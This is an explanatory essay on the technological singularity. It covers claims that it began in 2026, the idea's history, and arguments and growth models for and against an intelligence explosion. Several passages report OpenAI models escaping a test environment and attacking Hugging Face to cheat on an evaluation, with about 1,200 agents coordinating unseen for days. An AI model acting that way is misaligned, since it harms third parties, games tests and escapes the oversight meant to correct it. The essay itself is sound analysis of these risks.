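# The singularity as a forecast, and what it means for military AI today

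## What do people mean by the singularity?

The singularity, or technological singularity, is a predicted point at which machines surpass human intelligence and technical change becomes too fast for people to foresee or control. Most people who expect it think AI systems will help build better AI systems, which will then help build even better ones. The word comes from mathematics, though technologists usually use it more loosely. In mathematics, it can mean a point in time at which a quantity grows without limit. For example, the fraction 1/(10 − t) equals 1 when t is 9 and 100 when t is 9.99, and it has no value when t is 10.

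For decades the idea interested mainly mathematicians, futurists and science-fiction writers. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies began to say the singularity was under way.

### The announcements of 2026

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said on a podcast in early January that "we have entered the technological singularity" (LaPresse, 2026). He likened it to an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing returns. He sounded more cautious by the end of the month, when he wrote only of the singularity's "very early stages" (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*). He was reacting to Moltbook, a social network where AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) post messages to one another.

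Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, told a Google conference in May that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity". In *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* (Albergotti, 2026), he said he takes the word to mean "the era that we're in". He told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026) that he had chosen provocative terms partly to get governments and economists to prepare. He still expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, to arrive only around 2030.

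Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, followed in July with "We are now, like, in the singularity." He spoke days after two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed with Altman when asked about the remark for *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Jackson wanted to see an AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself, whereas these models had been pursuing a task people gave them.

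Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity* that Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun that year. Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, had already written to their investors that the world entered it on January 1st. As evidence, they cited a 50% rise in new sign-ups to Stripe in a year and said the number of companies incorporating through one of its products had more than doubled.

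These people were not all describing the same event. Stripe's figures could be entirely accurate even if no machine had improved itself. Clark meant science moving faster than people can follow, Musk meant a change that nobody can reverse, and Hassabis meant an era that starts some years before AGI. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus complains that, as far as he knows, none of the executives has defined the term. He tries several definitions and finds that the world in 2026 meets none of them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher quoted in Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’*, also thinks the singularity has not arrived, but he accepts Hassabis's term "foothills". Much of the disagreement is about what the word means, and the word's history helps to explain why.

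### Where the idea came from

The earliest known use of the term comes from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a conversation with John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing. They discussed the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Vinge quotes the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and remarks that von Neumann was apparently still thinking of normal progress, without superhuman minds.

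In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he expected such a machine to design better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion".

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author, connected Good's machine with von Neumann's word, "singularity", and popularized the combination. He considered superhuman intelligence essential. Without it, he thought, fast progress would bring only a glut of riches that society never properly absorbed. But the intelligence didn't have to be a computer program. He listed four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. DT Next's *AI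 hype* credits him with a more precise definition than he gave, in which machine intelligence overtakes ours and begins improving itself.

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil used the term for the point when AI exceeds the combined intelligence of all humanity, which he expected around 2045. He also predicted that people would merge with their machines through brain implants and nanotechnology. By then, "singularity" could refer to von Neumann's accelerating progress, Good's intelligence explosion, Vinge's superhuman minds or Kurzweil's merger of people and machines.

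### Acceleration, horizon and explosion

If we leave aside the merger with machines, three claims remain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, made much the same division in 2007 and argued that the versions conflict with one another. At the least, evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The mildest claim is that technology keeps accelerating. If some measure of progress doubles every two years, its yearly gains keep growing but its percentage growth rate stays the same, and a graph of it looks flat in the past and steep at the end whichever year the graph stops. Altman describes progress this way in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay of June 2025, and calls it "one smooth curve". This is correct for exponential growth, but it fits poorly with his announcement a year later, because no point on a smooth exponential marks an entry into the singularity. He would need to name a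 threshold on the curve, and Marcus is right that he never does so in the essay.

A different claim is that the singularity is a point beyond which people can't predict the future. Vinge called it a point where "our models must be discarded", and he reported that science-fiction writers already felt an opaque wall across the future. He reasoned that people can no more foresee a world run by far greater minds than animals can foresee ours. This claim concerns the limits of forecasters as much as the powers of machines, since wars and pandemics also make the future hard to predict without any superintelligence. People who talk of a horizon don't always treat the future beyond it as unpredictable. Altman opens his essay by announcing that humanity is past the event horizon, then forecasts AI systems with novel insights for 2026, useful robots perhaps for 2027, and a 2030s in which people still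 swim in lakes.

The boldest claim is Good's explosion, in which machine intelligence improves itself. Unlike the other two, it includes a mechanism, so researchers can check whether AI speeds up AI research and whether each round of improvement makes the next one easier or quicker. Acceleration can happen without an explosion. Vinge noted that computer hardware had improved steadily over several decades, and human engineers did that work. An explosion might also occur without the world becoming unpredictable overnight. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* argues that even a rapid explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life, because companies and governments adapt slowly.

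Vinge also described the signs people would notice before the singularity. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, new ideas would spread faster, and talk of the singularity would become commonplace. Most of what the executives pointed to in 2026 fits these signs better than it fits the singularity itself. This somewhat supports Hassabis's choice of words over Altman's, although acceleration that never led to an explosion would produce most of the same signs.

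### AGI, superintelligence and self-improvement

Four more terms turn up in nearly every argument about the singularity, often as if each brought the next along with it.

AGI is the most loosely defined of these terms. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that it had already been achieved. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, contrasted this with recent research papers that found it had not. Two months later Hassabis still expected it in 2030, though he and Huang were probably judging much the same systems.

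Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. AGI could exist without it. For example, a system might do the work of a competent accountant, translator or programmer but never get far beyond them because it learned the work from human examples. Vinge doubted that such a plateau would last. He thought that if people can build a machine equal to themselves, they will build a better one soon after. But he also saw that "better" is ambiguous. A human-level mind running a million times faster would outpace everyone, yet a dog's mind at that speed might think for a thousand years without having one human insight.

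Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. Superintelligence does not require it, since human engineers might build a superintelligent system themselves using larger and larger computers, then forbid it to do AI research. The process can also start well before AGI. Hassabis told Axios in May that coding agents were making engineers much more productive, which he called "soft self-improvement". Altman had earlier called the use of AI tools in AI research a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. In both cases, people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing facilities.

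Some critics do not count this at all. DT Next objects that a language model's internal settings stay fixed once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing it. It adds that every improvement still depends on a training run or engineering project that humans start. These facts about training are a fair reminder of how much human work remains, but the definition is stricter than Good's. His machine only had to design a better successor, not rewrite itself while running. His argument depends on how much of the designing machines do, which is a matter of degree.

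Finally, an intelligence explosion is a dramatic speed-up of AI progress that results from AI systems doing AI research, so that years of advances happen in months or less. Self-improvement doesn't necessarily lead to one. For example, if an AI makes a successor that is 10% better, that successor makes one 5% better than itself, and the gain keeps halving with each generation, no system will ever be more than about 21% better than the original, even if the process continues forever.

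Loss of control is separate from these rungs. It means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose actions they oppose, and quite a limited system could cause it if it ran in the wrong place. The Hugging Face break-in came partway to this. Jackson stressed that OpenAI could still shut the models down. Ó hÉigeartaigh stressed that the attack went on for several days before OpenAI's staff realised the model had reached the open internet, so they could not have stepped in sooner.

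### Why there may be no moment of surpassing

Most definitions of the singularity include the phrase "surpass human intelligence", which implies that a machine would do so on a particular day. Authors set different thresholds for this. Good's was surpassing the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, and Kurzweil's was surpassing humanity's combined intelligence. Altman uses another standard when he writes that ChatGPT is "in some big sense" already more powerful than any human who has ever lived.

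Even with an agreed bar, machines pass people in different abilities at different times, and in an order that is hard to guess from human schooling. In 1993 Vinge thought that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model, on more than 370 open problems. The next month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had worked out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, with the company's model Claude. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* connects this with a post by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote days later that "Superintelligence is arriving." Yet a few months earlier, Marcus had pointed to employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly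 hired people again.

DT Next concludes from this unevenness that humans and machines can't be ranked on a single scale, so the question of which is more intelligent has no answer. That counts against any forecast built on one overall score. It is a weaker objection to Good, who compared people and machines activity by activity. By his definition, a machine becomes ultraintelligent only when people have lost their last advantage, which could be long after they lost the first ones.

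His explosion, however, requires only that machines be very good at AI research, even if they are bad at running a hotel or comforting a child. So when AI "surpasses human intelligence" may matter less than when it can do AI research without human researchers.

### Weapons and the forecast

Weapons also depend on particular abilities, such as telling a tank from a bus. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. One example is a drone that searches an area and attacks whatever it classifies as a tank. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself to a tank a soldier has chosen is semi-autonomous. Neither definition depends on how intelligent the software is.

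People still connect the singularity with military AI. Vinge argued that each advance in automation offers such a compelling competitive advantage, including a military one, that a law against it would only ensure that someone else achieved it first. Someone who fears losing control of a superintelligence could draw the opposite conclusion, that people should keep machines from making decisions to kill while the machines are still simple enough to be refused that power. Both arguments base decisions about present machines on a forecast about future ones. This raises the questions of whether the forecast, especially of an intelligence explosion, is well founded, and whether it should affect what governments decide about autonomous weapons now.

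## How is an intelligence explosion supposed to happen, and does the argument hold?

### Good's argument

Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), an article that most authors date to 1965, by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would do so within the twentieth century, a forecast that appears in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*. His argument for an explosion takes only a few lines:

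1. An ultraintelligent machine could far surpass every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The machine in line 1 is ultraintelligent by definition, few people would deny line 2, and line 3 follows. The weak step is the one from line 3 to an explosion, which Good treats as obvious.

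The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplied some of the missing reasoning in *The Singularity*. His argument starts with people building a machine that designs machines better than they do. That machine can build something more intelligent than the best machine people could build. Since people built the first machine, it is no more intelligent than that best machine, so it can build something more intelligent than itself. Its successor can do the same, and so on.

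This gives a series of ever more intelligent machines, provided each machine does what it can. But the gains could keep halving until progress stalls, and lines 1 to 3 would still be true. They would also be true whether a generation took a week or fifty years.

Good also attached a condition that Chalmers omits when quoting him. In the full sentence, which appears in a book excerpt on Bookmate, the machine is the last invention people need to make only if it is "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. This condition matters a lot to whether anyone should want an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't affect whether one would happen.

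### Chalmers's stricter version

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine. What he calls AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
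3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line also includes the words "absent defeaters", meaning unless something stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so someone could accept the whole argument without expecting a sudden change. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him.

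He gives two arguments that AI is possible. First, the brain appears to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, ought to manage it faster.

Whether people can get from human-level AI to AI+ (AI more intelligent than humans) depends on how they built the human-level AI. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level intelligence, but Chalmers points out that getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain more exactly won't make it more intelligent either. Machine learning is different, because people can usually improve the learning method or extend the training. Chalmers expects that whoever trains a human-level system will soon learn how to train a better one.

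The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's explosion. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ system, AI₀ its maker, and δ the ratio of AI₁'s intelligence to AI₀'s, which is greater than 1. If every AIₙ can build an AIₙ₊₁ at least δ times as intelligent as itself, enough generations will reach any level of intelligence. If δ is 1.1, meaning each system is 10% more intelligent than its maker, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations.

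Chalmers fills the gap in Good's argument by assuming what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. A designer that is 10% more intelligent can then produce designs that are 10% more intelligent too, so the steps don't shrink. Chalmers calls this the most crucial assumption in the argument. He adds that it would be enough for the thesis to hold for one kind of machine over a few dozen generations.

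In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers retells a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. Suppose people train a "superteacher" who surpasses all existing teachers. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher trains still better teachers, and a teaching explosion follows. Nobody expects such an explosion. A teacher who is 10% better probably doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and a human brain can only take in so much. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so whatever makes Good's argument more convincing must come from facts about AI design.

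Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence", which helps answer critics who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. This version requires one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and other abilities that improve along with it. Which abilities would improve is a separate question, and he lists waging war and making peace among those that might not. A system that programmed far better than any person might be no better than a person at planning a military campaign, though it might be able to build another system that was.

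Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is that people or machines will choose not to keep building more intelligent machines. When cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, discussed whether the government would try to prevent such AI, the consensus was that it would not, because prevention would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

### Rival accounts of the explosion

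Good's argument doesn't specify exactly what improves, or how many people and machines take part. Four accounts have since appeared, and they imply different things about what the world would look like along the way.

Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have mostly had a single system in mind. Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" in 1998 for a program that is good enough at design to start improving itself. By 2017, when he wrote *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he regarded self-improvement as only one part of a wider question, how a system's power grows with more resources and better design. He still thought one mind could outpace a civilization. His evidence includes a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated online under four chess masters. Yudkowsky concludes that people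 pool their thinking badly, presumably because speech is a slow connection between brains.

Thorstad (2024) describes and criticizes Bostrom's version of the argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Bostrom holds that the speed at which a system improves equals the design effort going into it divided by how hard it is to improve. He thinks the jump to superintelligence will probably take between minutes and a few years, and that one project would then be likely to get far enough ahead to dominate the world. On his account, that project's lead would grow even if the outside economy contributed almost nothing.

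The economist Robin Hanson disagreed in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" imitates the sound of something taking off.) He expected growth to be spread across many firms and tools, because a firm with a better tool can sell it, and rivals can copy it or build on it. If he is right, the leading developers should stay fairly close together, and ordinary economic statistics should show the acceleration as it happens. If Yudkowsky is right, those statistics might show nothing unusual until it was over.

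Hanson also told Chalmers that his conclusion was too weak to matter, since human intelligence is already growing through culture and a steady rise in IQ scores of about three points a decade. Chalmers answers that three centuries at that rate would add 90 points, an impressive gain but far smaller than the gap between a mouse and a person. His arithmetic seems right to me.

Hanson's reply is weakest on timing, because cultural growth has so far taken many thousands of years to produce gaps of that size.

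Tom Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, instead distinguish three kinds of intelligence explosion by what the AI systems would improve: software alone, software and chip design, or the whole economy. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which Davidson co-wrote, concentrates on software. It describes a feedback loop in which AI systems that do research act as extra researchers and produce better AI systems, which add still more research capacity. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that once AI matches human experts at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, compared with the thousands these companies now employ.

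The software loop is quick because a company can use an improved model almost immediately, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. A software-driven explosion would therefore speed up progress on a roughly fixed stock of chips, and outsiders might see little of it. An explosion through the whole economy would be slower and easy to notice, because it would require building factories and power stations. Either could happen in one company or in many, so this account is partly compatible with both Yudkowsky's and Hanson's.

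James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, writing in *Science* in March 2026, reject the picture of a lone machine. According to a blog post on their paper, *The Intelligence Explosion*, they argue that every earlier explosion of intelligence was social. Primate intelligence rose with group size rather than with how difficult their habitats were, and language let each generation build on the knowledge of the last. Writing, law and bureaucracy then preserved that knowledge in institutions. They predict that ability will grow with the number of agents and people and with how well they are organised, even when no individual model improves.

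Chan and colleagues report that in the Hugging Face break-in, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation coordinated through a makeshift message board. None of them built a better AI, so this was not an intelligence explosion, but it does weaken the lesson Yudkowsky draws from Kasparov's victory. If human crowds think badly because speech is slow, crowds of programs that exchange information quickly may think well.

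### Thorstad on growth

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the claim that the predicted growth in intelligence would follow.

Thorstad's most damaging criticism concerns Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers thought the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high over a long run of improvements. He also suspects that some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers,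 in which case the example is about design ability rather than intelligence. Chalmers could restate his thesis in terms of design ability alone, but then Turing's machines would have to be good designers themselves, and they weren't designers at all.

Thorstad's general argument is that growth usually slows. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the remaining fish are the hardest to catch. Bottlenecks also limit growth. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth doesn't change, the whole process gets only ten times faster. Growth also faces physical limits, such as energy and the size of atoms. He also cites a 1960 model which implied that the number of people on Earth would become infinite by 2026 if population growth kept accelerating as it had.

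The best reply is that diminishing returns don't by themselves rule out acceleration, because progress can still speed up if the amount of research grows fast enough. Thorstad acknowledges in a footnote that his claim is about what a fixed amount of research produces, not about how much research AI systems will supply. Chan and colleagues focus on whether growth in research effort will outpace the decline in what each unit of effort produces. Their central estimates favour acceleration, though with wide uncertainty.

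Thorstad's evidence on performance is less convincing. He cites a survey in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go and several scientific tasks. But chess and Go ratings use the Elo scale, on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten, so a linear gain in Elo is an exponential gain in the odds. Chalmers had already warned that an explosion on one measure of intelligence can look ordinary on another, and this applies to sceptics' evidence too.

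The two sides also mean different things by an explosion. Thorstad is arguing against sustained, accelerating growth that carries machines several orders of magnitude beyond people. He says such extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and Chalmers's Turing example isn't that. Chan and colleagues mean years of progress made in months, which could happen and then taper off. Thorstad accepts that falling research productivity may be no severe threat to progress "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". He could therefore be right to doubt sustained growth on that scale, and the shorter burst could still happen.

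### Walsh on improving the improver

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Toby Walsh (2016), an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expects machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years. He denies only that runaway growth in their intelligence would follow. He gives six arguments, some of which are easy to answer.

Toby Walsh uses Vinge's example of a dog that thinks very fast to argue that speed doesn't add intelligence. That may be true of dogs, since speed does little for a mind that can't do the work at all, but it greatly helps a mind that can. Chalmers asks his readers to imagine a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years.

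Walsh also sees no reason why the human level should be a tipping point, given how often science has shown that people are less special than they thought. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answers with a thesis from the theory of computation that an idealised person and a general-purpose computer can compute the same things. This doesn't help much, because ordinary laptops are already general-purpose computers and haven't caused an intelligence explosion. A better answer is that people do most of the thinking in AI research, so a machine that matches them there adds to the workforce in a way that no earlier machine did.

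Walsh also argues that physics constrains every machine and that some problems are beyond any computer. But there's no sign that people are close to these limits. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites Bostrom's argument that an AI might think up to a million times faster than a person. Chalmers, replying to a similar objection from another critic, notes that if brains are computers in the mathematical sense, then mice and Einstein belong to the same class of computer. That class evidently allows large differences in intelligence.

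Walsh also raises the objection of diminishing returns. Yampolskiy replies that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as in the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, where every term is smaller than the last. His reply is limited, though, because such growth can be very slow, and this sum needs 12,367 terms to pass 10.

Walsh rates among his strongest arguments the point that being good at a task is different from being good at improving your ability to do it. He observed that deep learning had made computers far better at recognising speech, but that this progress had not improved deep learning itself, which people still had to improve by hand. People also find it much easier to learn a new skill than to become better learners. Yampolskiy responds that a superintelligent system would by definition be better than people at everything, including AI research. But he admits that Walsh's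 objection is probably the strongest of those he answers, and his definition doesn't show that any real system would become superintelligent.

Progress since 2016 is a better reply to Walsh than Yampolskiy's. The speech recognisers of 2016 could contribute nothing to AI research, but Chan and colleagues report that the best systems of 2026 complete research tasks that take human experts hours or days. Part of improving AI is ordinary work, such as writing code and running experiments, which a machine can learn like any other task. Walsh's distinction still matters for the rest of the work, and success at these tasks doesn't show that each generation's gains will be as large as the last's.

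### Chollet on environment and culture

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called an intelligence explosion impossible in a 2017 essay. He held that intelligence always belongs to a larger system of body, upbringing, tools and culture, so improving the brain alone achieves little. He pointed out that children who grow up in the wild don't develop human intelligence, and that people with exceptional IQs don't take over the world. He also argued that civilization has long been improving its own problem-solving at a roughly linear pace, and that AI will be one more tool in that process. MIRI published a reply by Yudkowsky, which quotes Chollet at length.

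He argued partly from the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He inferred that there is no general intelligence. Yudkowsky answers with Laplace's rule for coin tosses, which puts the probability of heads on the next toss at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a probability of 1/6. The rule is useless for a fair coin, but it does well for a coin with any bias, even when the bias isn't known in advance. The theorem fails as an objection because it counts every patternless world equally with the patterned ones, while people live in a world full of patterns, where some methods are more general than others.

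Chollet's objection about culture is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go in three days by playing against itself and far surpassed what humans had learned over centuries. He asks why a machine that can do without human culture in Go couldn't also do without it in reasoning generally. One answer is that Go is very well suited to this kind of learning, because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and the program learns immediately who won. An AI researcher, by contrast, often has to train a model to find out whether an idea works. Even so, Chan and colleagues think AI agents can test many changes to AI software quickly, while research in fields such as biology may depend on slower and noisier results from the real world. Chollet's objection is therefore stronger against an explosion in medicine, or in tactics on a real battlefield, than against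 one in software.

Chollet and Yudkowsky both overreach a little on the pace of progress. Chollet wrote that self-improving systems cannot achieve exponential progress in practice, and Yudkowsky is right that world economic output refutes this. But the world economy takes decades to double and nearly everyone alive contributes to it, so as an example of self-improvement it is much more like Chollet's civilization, or Hanson's many firms, than a seed AI.

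Yudkowsky also imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster but who have no new laboratories. He guesses that progress might then be only 50 times faster. He therefore accepts that the researchers' surroundings could cancel most of the gain, but he still expects a large speedup. Chollet's argument requires surroundings to cancel almost all of it, and his example of feral children doesn't show that they would.

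### The premise that carries the weight

In his reply to 26 commentaries on his article, Chalmers wrote that the success of his arguments may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and called it "a mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had focused on it. He was right about its importance, because the argument for an explosion can do without brain simulation, the word "intelligence" and the lone machine, but it fails if each round of improvement yields much less than the one before.

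Reasoning alone can't settle the thesis, because its definitions allow for a series of improvements that stalls as well as one that explodes. Philosophers' evidence comes mostly from other processes. Yudkowsky asks how large the returns are on reinvesting thought in better thinking, and he argues from evolution that they can be high. Hominid brains kept growing over the last few million years, so he infers that additional brain size must have brought increasing benefits. Thorstad argues the opposite from computer chips, where steady progress took ever more research. Both cases are evidence, but they differ from AI designing better AI, because natural selection involves no designer and, for most of their history, chips did little of the work of designing new chips.

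The thesis is also somewhat stronger than an explosion requires. Chalmers compares the intelligence of one system with that of its maker, but a company that runs twice as many AI researchers, or runs them twice as fast, may make quicker progress even if none of them is more intelligent. For an explosion, their combined research effort has to grow faster than improvements get harder to find.

Investigators could, at least in principle, measure how much each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, and how much of the speed-up comes from the systems themselves rather than from extra computing power. Chan and colleagues ask governments to require standard reports on such matters, because much of the data exists only inside the companies that are automating their research.

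## What would make progress run away, mathematically?

Computer scientists and economists have used equations to model whether research effort can grow fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding improvements. In these equations, progress keeps speeding up above one threshold, and above a higher one it would reach infinity by a definite date.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Let A be some measure of AI capability, and let dA/dt be the speed at which it rises. In the simplest model of self-improvement, that speed depends on A itself:

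dA/dt = kA^p

Here k is a constant and p measures how strongly present capability helps further progress. Doubling A doubles the speed of progress if p is 1, less than doubles it if p is below 1, and more than doubles it if p is above 1.

Under this equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. The table gives the first three doubling times in years, starting from A = 1 with k = 1.

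| p | First doubling | Second | Third | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | Straight line |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 | Between a line and an exponential |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | Exponential |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | Infinite after one year |

When p is above 1, each doubling takes a constant fraction of the time the last one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If A starts at A₀, that time is 1/(k(p − 1)A₀^(p−1)). For example, A = 1/(10 − t) solves the equation with p = 2, k = 1 and a starting value of 0.1.

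The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, worked out that as p falls toward 1, the infinity moves further into the future but never disappears. If p is 1.01, it arrives after 100 years on the table's scale. By then an ordinary exponential with the same start would have multiplied A by more than 10^43, so some physical limit would almost certainly have stopped the process long before. The mathematical difference between an exponent of 1 and one barely above it therefore hardly matters in practice.

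### Solomonoff's computers

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published a model of this kind in 1985. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a simplified version. Suppose AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes them two years. They now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on:

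2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

After ten doublings, computers are 1,024 times faster and 3.996 years have passed. At four years, the speed becomes infinite. At each doubling, the speed equals 4/(4 − t), which is again growth with p = 2.

Solomonoff's own version, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), also includes money. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years when human computer scientists do the work, and proportionally faster as AI systems enlarge their community. If a year's budget at first buys AI equal to the whole human community, the model reaches infinity in about 4½ years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21½, so cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that his equations would stop working, but he thought the community could well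 grow a hundredfold in the 11 years of the second case.

In an earlier note, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), Moravec assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, computers improve exponentially, as they had for decades. If computers add knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, there is a singularity. Moravec thought his original assumption about speed was too optimistic, so he tried weaker ones. He found that a singularity still occurs if computing power rises only as the square of knowledge, but that growth is only exponential if the two rise in proportion.

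The programmer Hal Finney objected that knowledge would grow more slowly than computing power, because returns diminish and large numbers of computers and people are hard to coordinate. His objection appears in the mailing-list message *Re: Hans Moravec* (Hanson, 1999). The model most researchers now start from has a term for each of these problems.

### The standard research model

The economist Charles Jones introduced that model in 1995 to explain technological progress across an economy:

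dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is now the quality of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive the researchers are. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating work or getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δL^λ A^(−β). If β is 0.5 and technology becomes four times as good, the same researchers achieve only half the percentage growth they did before. A fixed workforce can't sustain even exponential growth in this model. Technology had nevertheless grown exponentially, which Jones attributed to exponential population growth.

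AI could supply the extra researchers. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour each unit of computing power provides, and let C be the stock of computing power. If AI does all the research, then L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C held fixed, this has the same form as the first equation, with p = 1 + λ − β, so p exceeds 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. Each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which multiplies research output by 2^λ, but new ideas also become harder to find, which divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.3 each time A doubles, so each doubling takes about 19% less time than the last.

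Ord writes r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, but Chan and colleagues write r for the ratio λ/β. In the example just given, the exponent is 1.3 and the ratio is 2. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ > β, so the threshold is the same in both papers, but their values of r can't be compared directly. From here on, r means the ratio.

Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the ratio doesn't depend on how technology is measured, which is useful because technology has no natural unit. If researchers recorded the square of A instead of A, the exponent in the example would fall from 1.3 to 1.15, but the ratio would still be 2. However, the ratio alone doesn't determine how quickly growth accelerates. If λ is 0.06 and β is 0.03, r is again 2, yet each doubling takes only about 2% less time than the last.

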